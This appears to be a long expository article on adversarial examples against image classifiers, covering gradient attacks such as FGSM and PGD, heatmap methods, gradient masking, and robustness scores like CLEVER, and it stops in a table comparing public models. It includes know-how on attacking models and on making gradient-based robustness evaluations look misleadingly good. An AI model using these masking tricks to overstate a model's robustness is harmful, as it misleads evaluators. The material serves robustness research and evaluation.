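# Using sensitivity analysis and heatmaps to improve robustness against adversarial examples

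## Adversarial examples, input gradients and heatmaps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the textbook case, a model labels a photograph "panda", an attacker adds a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the model gives the new picture a different label. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines the term more broadly, as any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Research on images usually still requires the change to be small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes the distance ‖x − x̃‖ between the original x and the altered x̃ as very small.

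Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a model give an image a chosen wrong label, and got the image classifier AlexNet to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". They also compared these changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A classifier still got 51% of the digits right when noise made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, and a harmful direction can be found from the model's gradient with little computation.

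### The perturbation budget and what the attacker knows

Researchers pin down "slightly" with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow an attacker. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Let a classifier g compute one score per class and pick the class with the highest, and let it correctly put an input x in class c. Then z is an adversarial example for x if

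$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z)\le\varepsilon, \qquad z\in\mathcal{D},$$

where 𝒟 is the set of legal inputs (for images, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1) and d is a distance.

The size of a change to an input is usually measured with one of two distances. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They permit different attacks. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, roughly 8 of the 255 brightness steps, an attacker may shift all 3,072 values by that amount, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rules that out but lets the attacker change one value by 0.5, which is very visible. Both norms only roughly approximate what people notice, and they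 suit text badly because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Having only black-box access does not hinder attackers much, because they can estimate gradients from the outputs, or build a substitute model and use the adversarial examples that fool it against the original. NIST reports that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence as well as the model and designs the attack to get around it.

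### The input gradient as a weapon

The input gradient is the derivative of a model's output, or of its loss, with respect to each input feature. It has one entry per pixel, and software computes it with a single backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights. The choice between output and loss makes a difference. The logit gradient is the derivative of one class's raw score, before the model turns scores into probabilities. The loss gradient is the derivative of the training loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For the usual cross-entropy loss with true class y, the two are related by

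$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x z_i \;-\; \nabla_x z_y,$$

where z_i is the logit of class i and p_i its probability. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and the loss gradient nearly vanishes, even where the logit gradients are large. A map of one can look empty while a map of the other is full of structure.

The simplest attack takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

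$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The sign shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. The attack works so well because these small changes add up. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the GoogLeNet classifier gave to an image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

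*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is fast but not optimal. Iterative attacks, mainly projected gradient descent (PGD), take many smaller steps. They recompute the gradient after each step and, if the perturbation exceeds the budget, bring it back within the limit.

### How heatmaps are made

A heatmap is a picture laid over an input, with colour marking how much each part matters. Each method defines "matters" in its own way. The formulas below follow *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods. Throughout, f is the score being examined, usually a logit.

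The oldest kind of heatmap uses the plain gradient. It colours each pixel by ∂f/∂x_i, or by its absolute value or square, to show where a small change would alter the score most. These maps tend to look noisy. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) attributes part of the noise to the network's rectifier units, which are either on or off. The gradient jumps whenever a unit switches, so it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

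Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. A pixel scores highly only if the model's output is sensitive to it and its value is nonzero.

Integrated gradients starts from a reference input x′, often a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input x, averaging the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

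The values for all pixels add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed, and the total stays the same. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

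Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each "feature map" records where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. The result is stretched to the size of the image, giving a heatmap without pixel-level detail.

The remaining methods need no gradients and instead run the model repeatedly. Leave-one-out, or occlusion, replaces one feature or patch with a neutral value and records how far the score falls. LIME blanks out many random combinations of features, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients form the heatmap. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in score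 when a feature is added to those already present, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. An exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d features, which is impractical beyond about twenty features, so practical versions take samples or exploit the structure of the model.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A two-feature model shows why. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with zero as the neutral value, integrated gradients and the Shapley value credit each feature with ½. Leave-one-out credits each with 1, because removing either one reduces the score to zero, so the credits add up to twice the score. If the reference for integrated gradients is moved to (1, 0), x₂ gets all the credit. Each answer is correct for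 the comparison it makes, so "the heatmap" of a prediction is ambiguous without a named method and reference.

### Sensitivity is not attribution

For adversarial examples, the most important distinction is between sensitivity maps and attribution maps. A sensitivity map plots the input gradient to show where a small change would alter the output, while an attribution map shows how much each feature contributed to the current output. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference with a linear classifier, f(x) = Σ x_p w_p. Feature p has sensitivity |w_p| or w_p², regardless of its value x_p, and contributes x_p w_p to the output.

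For example, if the score is 3·x₁ + 1·x₂, the input x = (0.1, 2) has a score of 2.3.

| Feature | Value | Sensitivity | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The score is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but x₂ contributes 87% of the score, so sensitivity and contribution rank the features in opposite orders. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can lower the score by 0.3 through x₁ and by 0.1 through x₂, so three quarters of the possible reduction comes from the feature that contributes less. In general, how far an attacker can move a score depends on the size of the gradient, measured in the norm dual to the budget's norm. A defender who blanked out the top feature on the attribution map would delete x₂ and lose most of the evidence, while the attacker could still lower the score by 0.3 through x₁.

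In this example gradient times input, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, leave-one-out and SHAP all return the same contributions, 0.3 and 2, provided zero is the reference. They agree because the model is linear, but even here the contributions depend on where zero lies. Suppose someone records x₂ on a scale that starts 2 units higher and adds 2 to the model's constant term to compensate. The input becomes (0.1, 0), the score is still 2.3 and the sensitivities are still 3 and 1, but the contribution of x₂ under gradient times input is now 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) did much the same to a digit classifier in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, with pixel values running from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. The two networks gave identical outputs and matching plain gradient maps, but their gradient-times-input maps differed. Integrated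 gradients matched when the reference was the darkest pixel value in the data, but not when it was zero.

Sensitivity maps and relevance maps also differ on photographs. When Samek and colleagues mapped a network's response to a picture of a scooter, the sensitivity map highlighted empty street, because drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the scooter score. Relevance propagation highlighted the scooter. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The network's score is sensitive to the flowers because repainting them as rooster would raise it, though the flowers aren't evidence of a rooster. Montavon and colleagues distinguish what makes an image "more/less a car", which sensitivity analysis shows, from what makes it a car.

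Most researchers in this area see the difference as a weakness of sensitivity maps, which do explain decisions less well. When Samek and colleagues disturbed the regions that each map ranked highest, the class score fell faster with relevance propagation than with sensitivity maps. But the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small input changes, which is what matters to an attacker who can make only small changes. Sensitivity maps may well be better for judging vulnerability.

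### Three uses against adversarial examples

Researchers have used these maps to diagnose vulnerable models, train more robust ones, and detect or neutralise attacks. Each use has its own measure of success.

Diagnosis means computing maps on ordinary inputs and checking whether a property of the maps, such as the size of the gradient or how scattered it is, predicts how easily attackers fool the model. Robust accuracy measures this as the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Any measured figure is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to reduce this overestimate. It combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with another gradient-based attack called FAB and with Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. An input counts as robust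 only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack was proposed as the minimum test for a new defence and became the standard one. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack's gradient-free attack is particularly useful in heatmap studies because of gradient masking, in which small or useless gradients can both make PGD fail and make a sensitivity map look cleaner. A study that relied on PGD alone could mistake this for robustness.

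Training a sturdier model with maps means adding a term to the training loss. A gradient penalty makes large input gradients costly; other terms push the heatmap towards a desired shape, for instance towards the object and away from the background. The rival to beat is adversarial training, which attacks the training inputs afresh at each step and teaches the model the correct labels for them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisers:

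$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation δ in the allowed set 𝒮, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever that search finds. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a one-step version to cut one network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%. Using PGD for the inner search, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. NIST still lists adversarial training among the few defences that have remained effective, but notes that it requires more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

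Before the model classifies an input, a defender can blur or delete the parts that a heatmap marks, to neutralise a possible attack. A defender can also build a detector, a test that flags inputs as adversarial. In *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, Ko and Lim (2021) trained a small network for each digit class in MNIST to reproduce the gradient maps of clean images. An adversarial image tends to have an unusual gradient map, which the small network reproduces badly, so the detector flags any input whose reproduction error exceeds a threshold.

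A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Papers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a random adversarial input looks more suspicious to the detector than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Ko and Lim's detector averaged 0.958 against FGSM at ε = 0.1 when the attacker did not try to evade it. A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable when attacks are rare. If 10 adversarial inputs arrive among 10,000 harmless ones, a detector that catches all ten with a false-alarm rate of 5% also raises 500 false alarms, so about 2% of its warnings are genuine.

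## What theory says about gradients and vulnerability

Gradient maps can help against adversarial examples only if the size of a gradient is related to how easily an attacker can fool the model. For very small changes to the input, the two are related, and the relation can be derived in a few lines of calculus. For changes of a realistic size, the relation can disappear, and a model with almost no gradient may be as easy to fool as any other.

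### The worst small change

Close to an input x, the loss behaves almost like a flat slope. If an attacker changes pixel i by δ_i, then

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as the budget allows. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δ_i can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever happens to the other pixels. The best choice is the fast gradient sign step, which makes every term positive. The sum then comes to ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, or ε‖∇L‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget the pixels share one total length, so the attacker does best by changing each pixel in proportion to its derivative, and the sum comes to ε‖∇L‖₂. For any ℓp budget with p ≥ 1,

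$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \nabla L\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) states as a lemma that, to a first approximation, an attack of size ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by ε times the ℓq norm of the loss gradient, where ℓq is the dual of ℓp.

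In a simple linear classifier, coordinated pixel changes can shift the score a hundred times as much as random changes of the same size. Suppose the classifier takes grey images of 100 × 100 pixels, computes a score s = Σ w_i x_i + b, and picks one class if s is positive and the other if s is negative. Each of the 10,000 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by ε = 0.02. A sign attack chooses the changes so that all their contributions to the score have the same sign, which shifts it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, the contributions of ±0.0002 mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02.

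A heatmap of gradient sizes for this classifier is uniform and correctly shows no weak spot, because every pixel has the same sensitivity of 0.01. An attacker who could change only 100 of the pixels would shift the score by 0.02. The classifier is vulnerable because the sensitivities add up over the whole map, but readers can't see that total if the software rescales each map to its own brightest pixel before displaying it.

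A model whose heatmap has a single hot spot can be much safer than one whose heatmap is spread out. Suppose a second classifier has one weight of 1 and 9,999 weights of zero. Its heatmap is a single bright dot, and a sign attack with ε = 0.02 shifts its score by only 0.02. But under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can shift either classifier's score by 0.5, because both weight vectors have length 1. Whether a spread-out heatmap indicates a more vulnerable model than a concentrated one therefore depends on the norm that limits the attacker.

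### Larger inputs

The weights of ±0.01 in the example are not arbitrary. Before training, engineers usually give a network random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs each neuron receives, so that signals neither blow up nor die out on their way through the layers. A neuron with d inputs then has weights of size about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. With ε fixed at 0.02, the same rule gives these shifts in the score:

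| Number of inputs | Size of each weight | Shift from a sign attack | Typical shift from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 |

The effect of the sign attack grows with √d, while random noise of the same size stays harmless. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d, assuming a constant average weight. Weights would have to shrink in proportion to 1/d to stop the growth altogether. But according to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, a deep network starting from such small weights would lose its signal and fail to train.

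They prove the √d law for untrained networks of many layers, both fully connected and convolutional, with rectifier units. The proof adds up the contributions of all the paths that lead from a pixel to the output. A network with more connections has more paths, but the weights along each path are smaller, and the usual starting weights make the two effects cancel exactly. The layout of the network then drops out, and only the input dimension remains:

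$$\varepsilon_p\,\|\nabla L\|_q\ \propto\ \sqrt d .$$

Here ε_p grows with d so that the typical change per pixel stays the same. The proof assumes, among other things, that weights in different layers are independent, which stops being true once training begins. It doesn't cover residual networks, whose layers have shortcuts around them. Average pooling also makes the gradients smaller than the law predicts.

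To test whether the law still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with nearly the same structure at each size. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change with size. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and eventually stopped it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

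Enlarging images by copying pixels is an artificial test. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks and measured the mean squared change that an attacker needed to fool each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies the input dimension d by 39, so if the √d law held exactly, this squared change would fall 39-fold. Among the most robust models at each size, it fell about 6-fold for photographs of food and more than 20-fold for a task of naming which AI generator had made an image. For an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network, their figures imply drops of about 8-fold and 130-fold on the same two tasks. Larger images are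 easier to attack, but the rate varies far too much for a single law to describe.

A rival explanation is that vulnerability comes from the data. In high-dimensional spaces, almost every point can lie close to the edge of any large region. Shafahi and colleagues used this to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier if the images of each class are spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of that space real classes fill, and found that the share shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With their measured values, the theorem's lower limit on the probability of an adversarial example is negative and therefore uninformative. They leave open whether geometry or network design is the main cause. The copied-pixel experiment is evidence for network design, because vulnerability rose when copying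 added inputs but no information.

### How a small gradient can mislead

Suppose the 10,000-weight classifier correctly gives some image a score of 1. A sign attack needs ε = 0.01 to bring that score to zero, so an attacker with ε = 0.02 has twice the budget required. The cross-entropy loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−s)), and the ℓ1 norm of its gradient is

$$\|\nabla L\|_1=\frac{100}{1+e^{\,s}}\approx 27\quad\text{at } s=1 .$$

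If we now multiply the classifier's scores by 20, every score keeps its sign, so the classifier makes the same decision on every possible image and the same attacks succeed. But the score of this image is now 20, and the norm of the loss gradient is 2,000/(1 + e²⁰), or about 0.000004. Someone who judged robustness by the size of the loss gradient would rate the new version more than six million times as robust.

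The first-order formula now predicts that an attack with ε = 0.02 will raise the loss by less than a ten-millionth, but the attack takes the score from 20 to −20 and the loss from almost nothing to 20. The formula uses only the slope at the starting point, where the loss is nearly flat, and the attack moves the input far enough to reach the steep part. Shrinking the scores has a similar effect on the map. Dividing the original scores by 1,000 reduces the gradient norm from 27 to 0.05, again without changing any decisions.

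With exact arithmetic, the sign attack would still work on the multiplied version, because it uses only the signs of the derivatives. But computers round very small numbers to zero. If the scores are multiplied by 200, the gradient contains a factor of about e^(−200), which is too small for a 32-bit number. The computer stores the gradient as zero, which has no sign, so the attack leaves the image unchanged. An evaluator who ran only this attack would report perfect robustness.

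This is an extreme case of gradient masking. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, also counts gradients that are noisy or point the wrong way as masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which fits the example because the gradient shrinks gradually as the multiplier grows, until it vanishes.

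Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model that behaved in just this way. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was exactly zero, and 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 were ineffective. They divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves the model's decisions alone, and the attack then gave a much more accurate picture of its robustness. For AutoAttack they designed a loss that such rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

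$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. If all the logits are multiplied by the same factor, that factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

Masking can happen unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients from two networks trained on voting data, and attributes them to the limits of floating-point numbers when networks output answers with complete confidence. Masking can also occur in a defence that does offer some protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an attack on a published variant of adversarial training. The attacker multiplies the model's logits by a constant while searching for adversarial examples, and this alone lowered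 the model's accuracy by about 11%.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out when rounding distorts gradients the most. The relative error depends on the gap between the two largest logits, so they divide the logits by that gap and multiply by a constant chosen to keep the worst-case error small. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks using the resulting loss were stronger than attacks using plain cross-entropy or the difference of logits ratio. All these fixes help an attacker or evaluator who suspects that large or small logits are causing the problem, but an ordinary loss-gradient heatmap will still be blank.

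### Adding a term for curvature

The first-order formula can be turned into a guarantee if it includes its own error. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, define that error as the most by which the loss can exceed the straight-line prediction, over all inputs x and all changes v no larger than ε:

$$\omega(\varepsilon)=\sup_{x,\;\|v\|\le\varepsilon}\Big[L(x+v)-L(x)-\nabla L(x)\cdot v\Big].$$

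For a smooth loss, they take ω(ε) = Cε², where C is the greatest curvature anywhere. The gradient's contribution grows as ε and the curvature's as ε², so the gradient dominates when ε is small enough. ReLU networks consist of flat pieces joined at edges where the slope jumps, so they have no curvature in the usual sense, but the definition of ω still applies.

Let L₀ be a threshold such that the model is always right when its loss is below L₀. After an attack of size ε, the loss is at most L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖\* + ω(ε), where the asterisk marks the dual norm. If this total stays below L₀, no attack within the budget can succeed. Rearranged, the condition is

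$$\frac{L_0-L(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla L(x)\|_*}\ \ge\ \varepsilon .$$

A robust prediction therefore needs a small gradient, a loss well below the threshold, and a gradient that changes little nearby. A heatmap shows only the gradient at one point, not the loss or how much the gradient changes nearby.

The classifier whose scores were multiplied by 20 shows why the condition needs ω. For two classes, L₀ is log 2, or about 0.69. Without ω, the safe distance would be 0.69 divided by 0.000004, or roughly 168,000, which is absurd for pixels that run from 0 to 1. But the classifier's loss can rise by 20 within ε = 0.02 when the gradient predicts almost no rise, so ω(0.02) is at least 20. The numerator is then negative, and the condition correctly gives no guarantee.

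Finlay and Oberman use a simpler version of the bound, which replaces the local gradient and ω with the largest gradient anywhere, to explain why changing a network's softmax temperature gives no protection. The temperature is a number that divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. The distance the bound guarantees goes to zero whether the temperature is made very high or very low. A very high temperature shrinks the gradients, but it also makes the probabilities nearly equal, which moves the loss up to the threshold. A very low temperature makes the model look certain, but the loss becomes extremely steep somewhere between two classes.

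The bound is one of the main theoretical arguments for gradient penalties, but it depends on ω, which nobody can compute exactly except for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimate ω from samples, call the result a heuristic, and report that it fails on some test images.

### The CLEVER score and its critics

The sampling method they used came from CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced as a measure that needs no attack. It starts from logits and leaves the loss out. Let f_c be the logit of the predicted class and f_j that of some other class. The prediction changes to j only if the difference f_c − f_j falls to zero, and the difference cannot fall faster than its steepest slope in the neighbourhood. An attacker must therefore move the input at least as far as

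$$\min_{j\ne c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\displaystyle\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le R}\big\|\nabla (f_c-f_j)(x')\big\|_q},$$

or R, whichever is smaller. The denominator is a local Lipschitz constant, meaning a limit on how fast a function can change within a region. Multiplying the logits by 20 doesn't affect this quantity. In the linear example it is 1/100 = 0.01 before the multiplication and 20/2,000 = 0.01 after it, which in both cases is exactly the distance a sign attack needs.

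This would be a proof if the steepest slope were known, but for a deep network it isn't, so Weng and colleagues estimate it. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the input, compute the gradient norm at each point and keep the largest value from each batch. They then fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which comes from the statistics of extremes and has a finite upper end, to these 500 values and use that upper end as their estimate of the steepest slope.

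The scores look sensible on average. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with randomly chosen target labels, the mean ℓ2 score was 0.299, while a strong attack needed a mean distance of 0.647. But any score above the attack's distance on the same image is certainly wrong as a lower bound. Scores were too high in this way on 2% of the images for the ResNet-50 and 23% for another network, Inception-v3, usually by a small margin.

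A more basic problem with random sampling is that the samples almost never land in the part of the neighbourhood where the attacker is heading. In the 10,000-pixel example, random points within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 shift the score by about 0.01, whereas the attacker shifts it by 2. This doesn't matter for a linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere. But if a nonlinear model has a steep region in the attacker's direction, half a million random points could miss it.

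Goodfellow objected to CLEVER on the ground that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels before passing the image to a vulnerable network. Ordinary 8-bit images already use those levels, so the network works as before and is just as easy to fool. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so every randomly sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. The theory behind CLEVER does not apply to functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which satisfy the theory's conditions and can be made so narrow that the samples almost surely miss them. A user who gets a high score therefore can't tell from it whether the model is robust or the gradients have vanished.

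Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They pointed out that the score uses logits and so avoids the saturation caused by converting them into probabilities. For staircases, they borrowed a technique from attackers that runs the rounding step normally when computing the output but treats it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, cutting the colour depth of its inputs from 8 bits to 3. The mean score for random target labels fell from 0.356 to 0.262, so masking no longer inflated it. They also derived a version with a curvature term, much like Finlay and Oberman's bound. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its mean score for random targets was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the original version, while an attack needed a mean distance of 0.264.

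The reply addresses only masking that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user could find and remove the step that masks the gradients. The objection about unnoticed masking still holds, and sampled gradients in general cannot prove that there is no steep region. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes CLEVER as an attack-independent way to estimate robustness. The estimate is useful, and more trustworthy than the size of a loss gradient, but it is not a guarantee.

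### Changing the heatmap without changing the model's answers

Large or flattened scores mostly affect maps of the loss gradient. Many heatmaps use the gradient of a single logit instead, and these have a separate flaw, for which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a very short proof. Take any function g(x) of the input and add it to every logit, so that f̃_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x). The probability of class i becomes

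$$\tilde p_i=\frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}}=p_i .$$

All the probabilities are the same as before, for every input. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so the loss and its gradient are the same too. But the gradient of each logit is now

$$\nabla \tilde f_i=\nabla f_i+\nabla g .$$

Since g can be any differentiable function, the right choice of g can make the logit-gradient map show almost anything. Two models can give the same answer to every input and be fooled by the same adversarial examples, yet have completely different maps.

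Lerma and Lucas (2024), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. Their g was ten times the total activity at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. Before the alteration, Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits located a football and, for the class "maze", the lines on the grass in one picture, and a dog in another. Afterward, they all lit up the top-left corner, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the alteration, because g has no effect on the loss.

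The flaw affects every map of a single logit, including plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Lerma and Lucas extend the argument to relevance propagation. It must also apply to occlusion and SHAP when they measure changes in one logit, because g differs between the original input and the altered one. Maps of the loss gradient don't have this flaw, and neither do gradient maps of a probability or of the difference between two logits, where g cancels. PGD uses the loss and CLEVER uses logit differences, so the shift affects neither.

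Switching from logits to probabilities to escape the flaw brings back the problem of vanishing gradients, because a probability close to 1 hardly changes when the input does. The difference between two logits avoids both problems if the evaluator also divides the margin by the size of its gradient. Even this ratio fails against a staircase:

| Change to the model | Gradient of one logit | Loss gradient | Margin divided by the gradient norm of the logit difference |
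|---|---|---|---|
| Add one function to every logit | Can become almost anything | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multiply every logit by 20 | 20 times as large | Can nearly vanish | Unchanged |
| Round each pixel to 256 levels first | Zero almost everywhere | Zero almost everywhere | Infinite almost everywhere |

None of these changes makes the model any harder to fool with ordinary 8-bit images.

Srinivas and Fleuret add that loss gradients can also be manipulated. Adding a ripple of tiny height and very high frequency to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. With a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000, the derivative for a pixel can change by as much as 10. In the curvature bound, such a ripple makes ω large compared with the change in the loss predicted from the gradient.

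The proof shows what is possible, but ordinary networks are not designed to mislead anyone, and their logit-gradient maps often do pick out recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because each logit can be read as a rough measure of how typical an image is of that class, so the gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. If they are right, a clear outline of a dog in the map reflects what the network has learned about pictures of dogs. It need not reveal how the network tells dogs from cats, or how small a change would let an attacker make it confuse the two.

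## Comparisons of existing models

Among most published models, robust and fragile ones differ widely in the size of their loss gradients. A developer can in theory alter a model so that its gradients carry no information about its robustness, but these models have not been altered in this way.

### Gradient size in public models

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared three pairs of publicly available ImageNet classifiers, each with one model from standard training and one from adversarial training. One pair used ResNet-50, and the others used Swin-B and Swin-L, the base and large versions of the newer Swin Transformer. For each model, they averaged the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, over 10,000 images. They also ran AutoAttack and ten steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

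| Model and training | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Mean gradient norm | Mean where PGD fails | Mean where PGD succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.4% | 0% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 | 12 | 87 |
| Swin-B, standard | 84.8% | 0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 | 11 | 76 |
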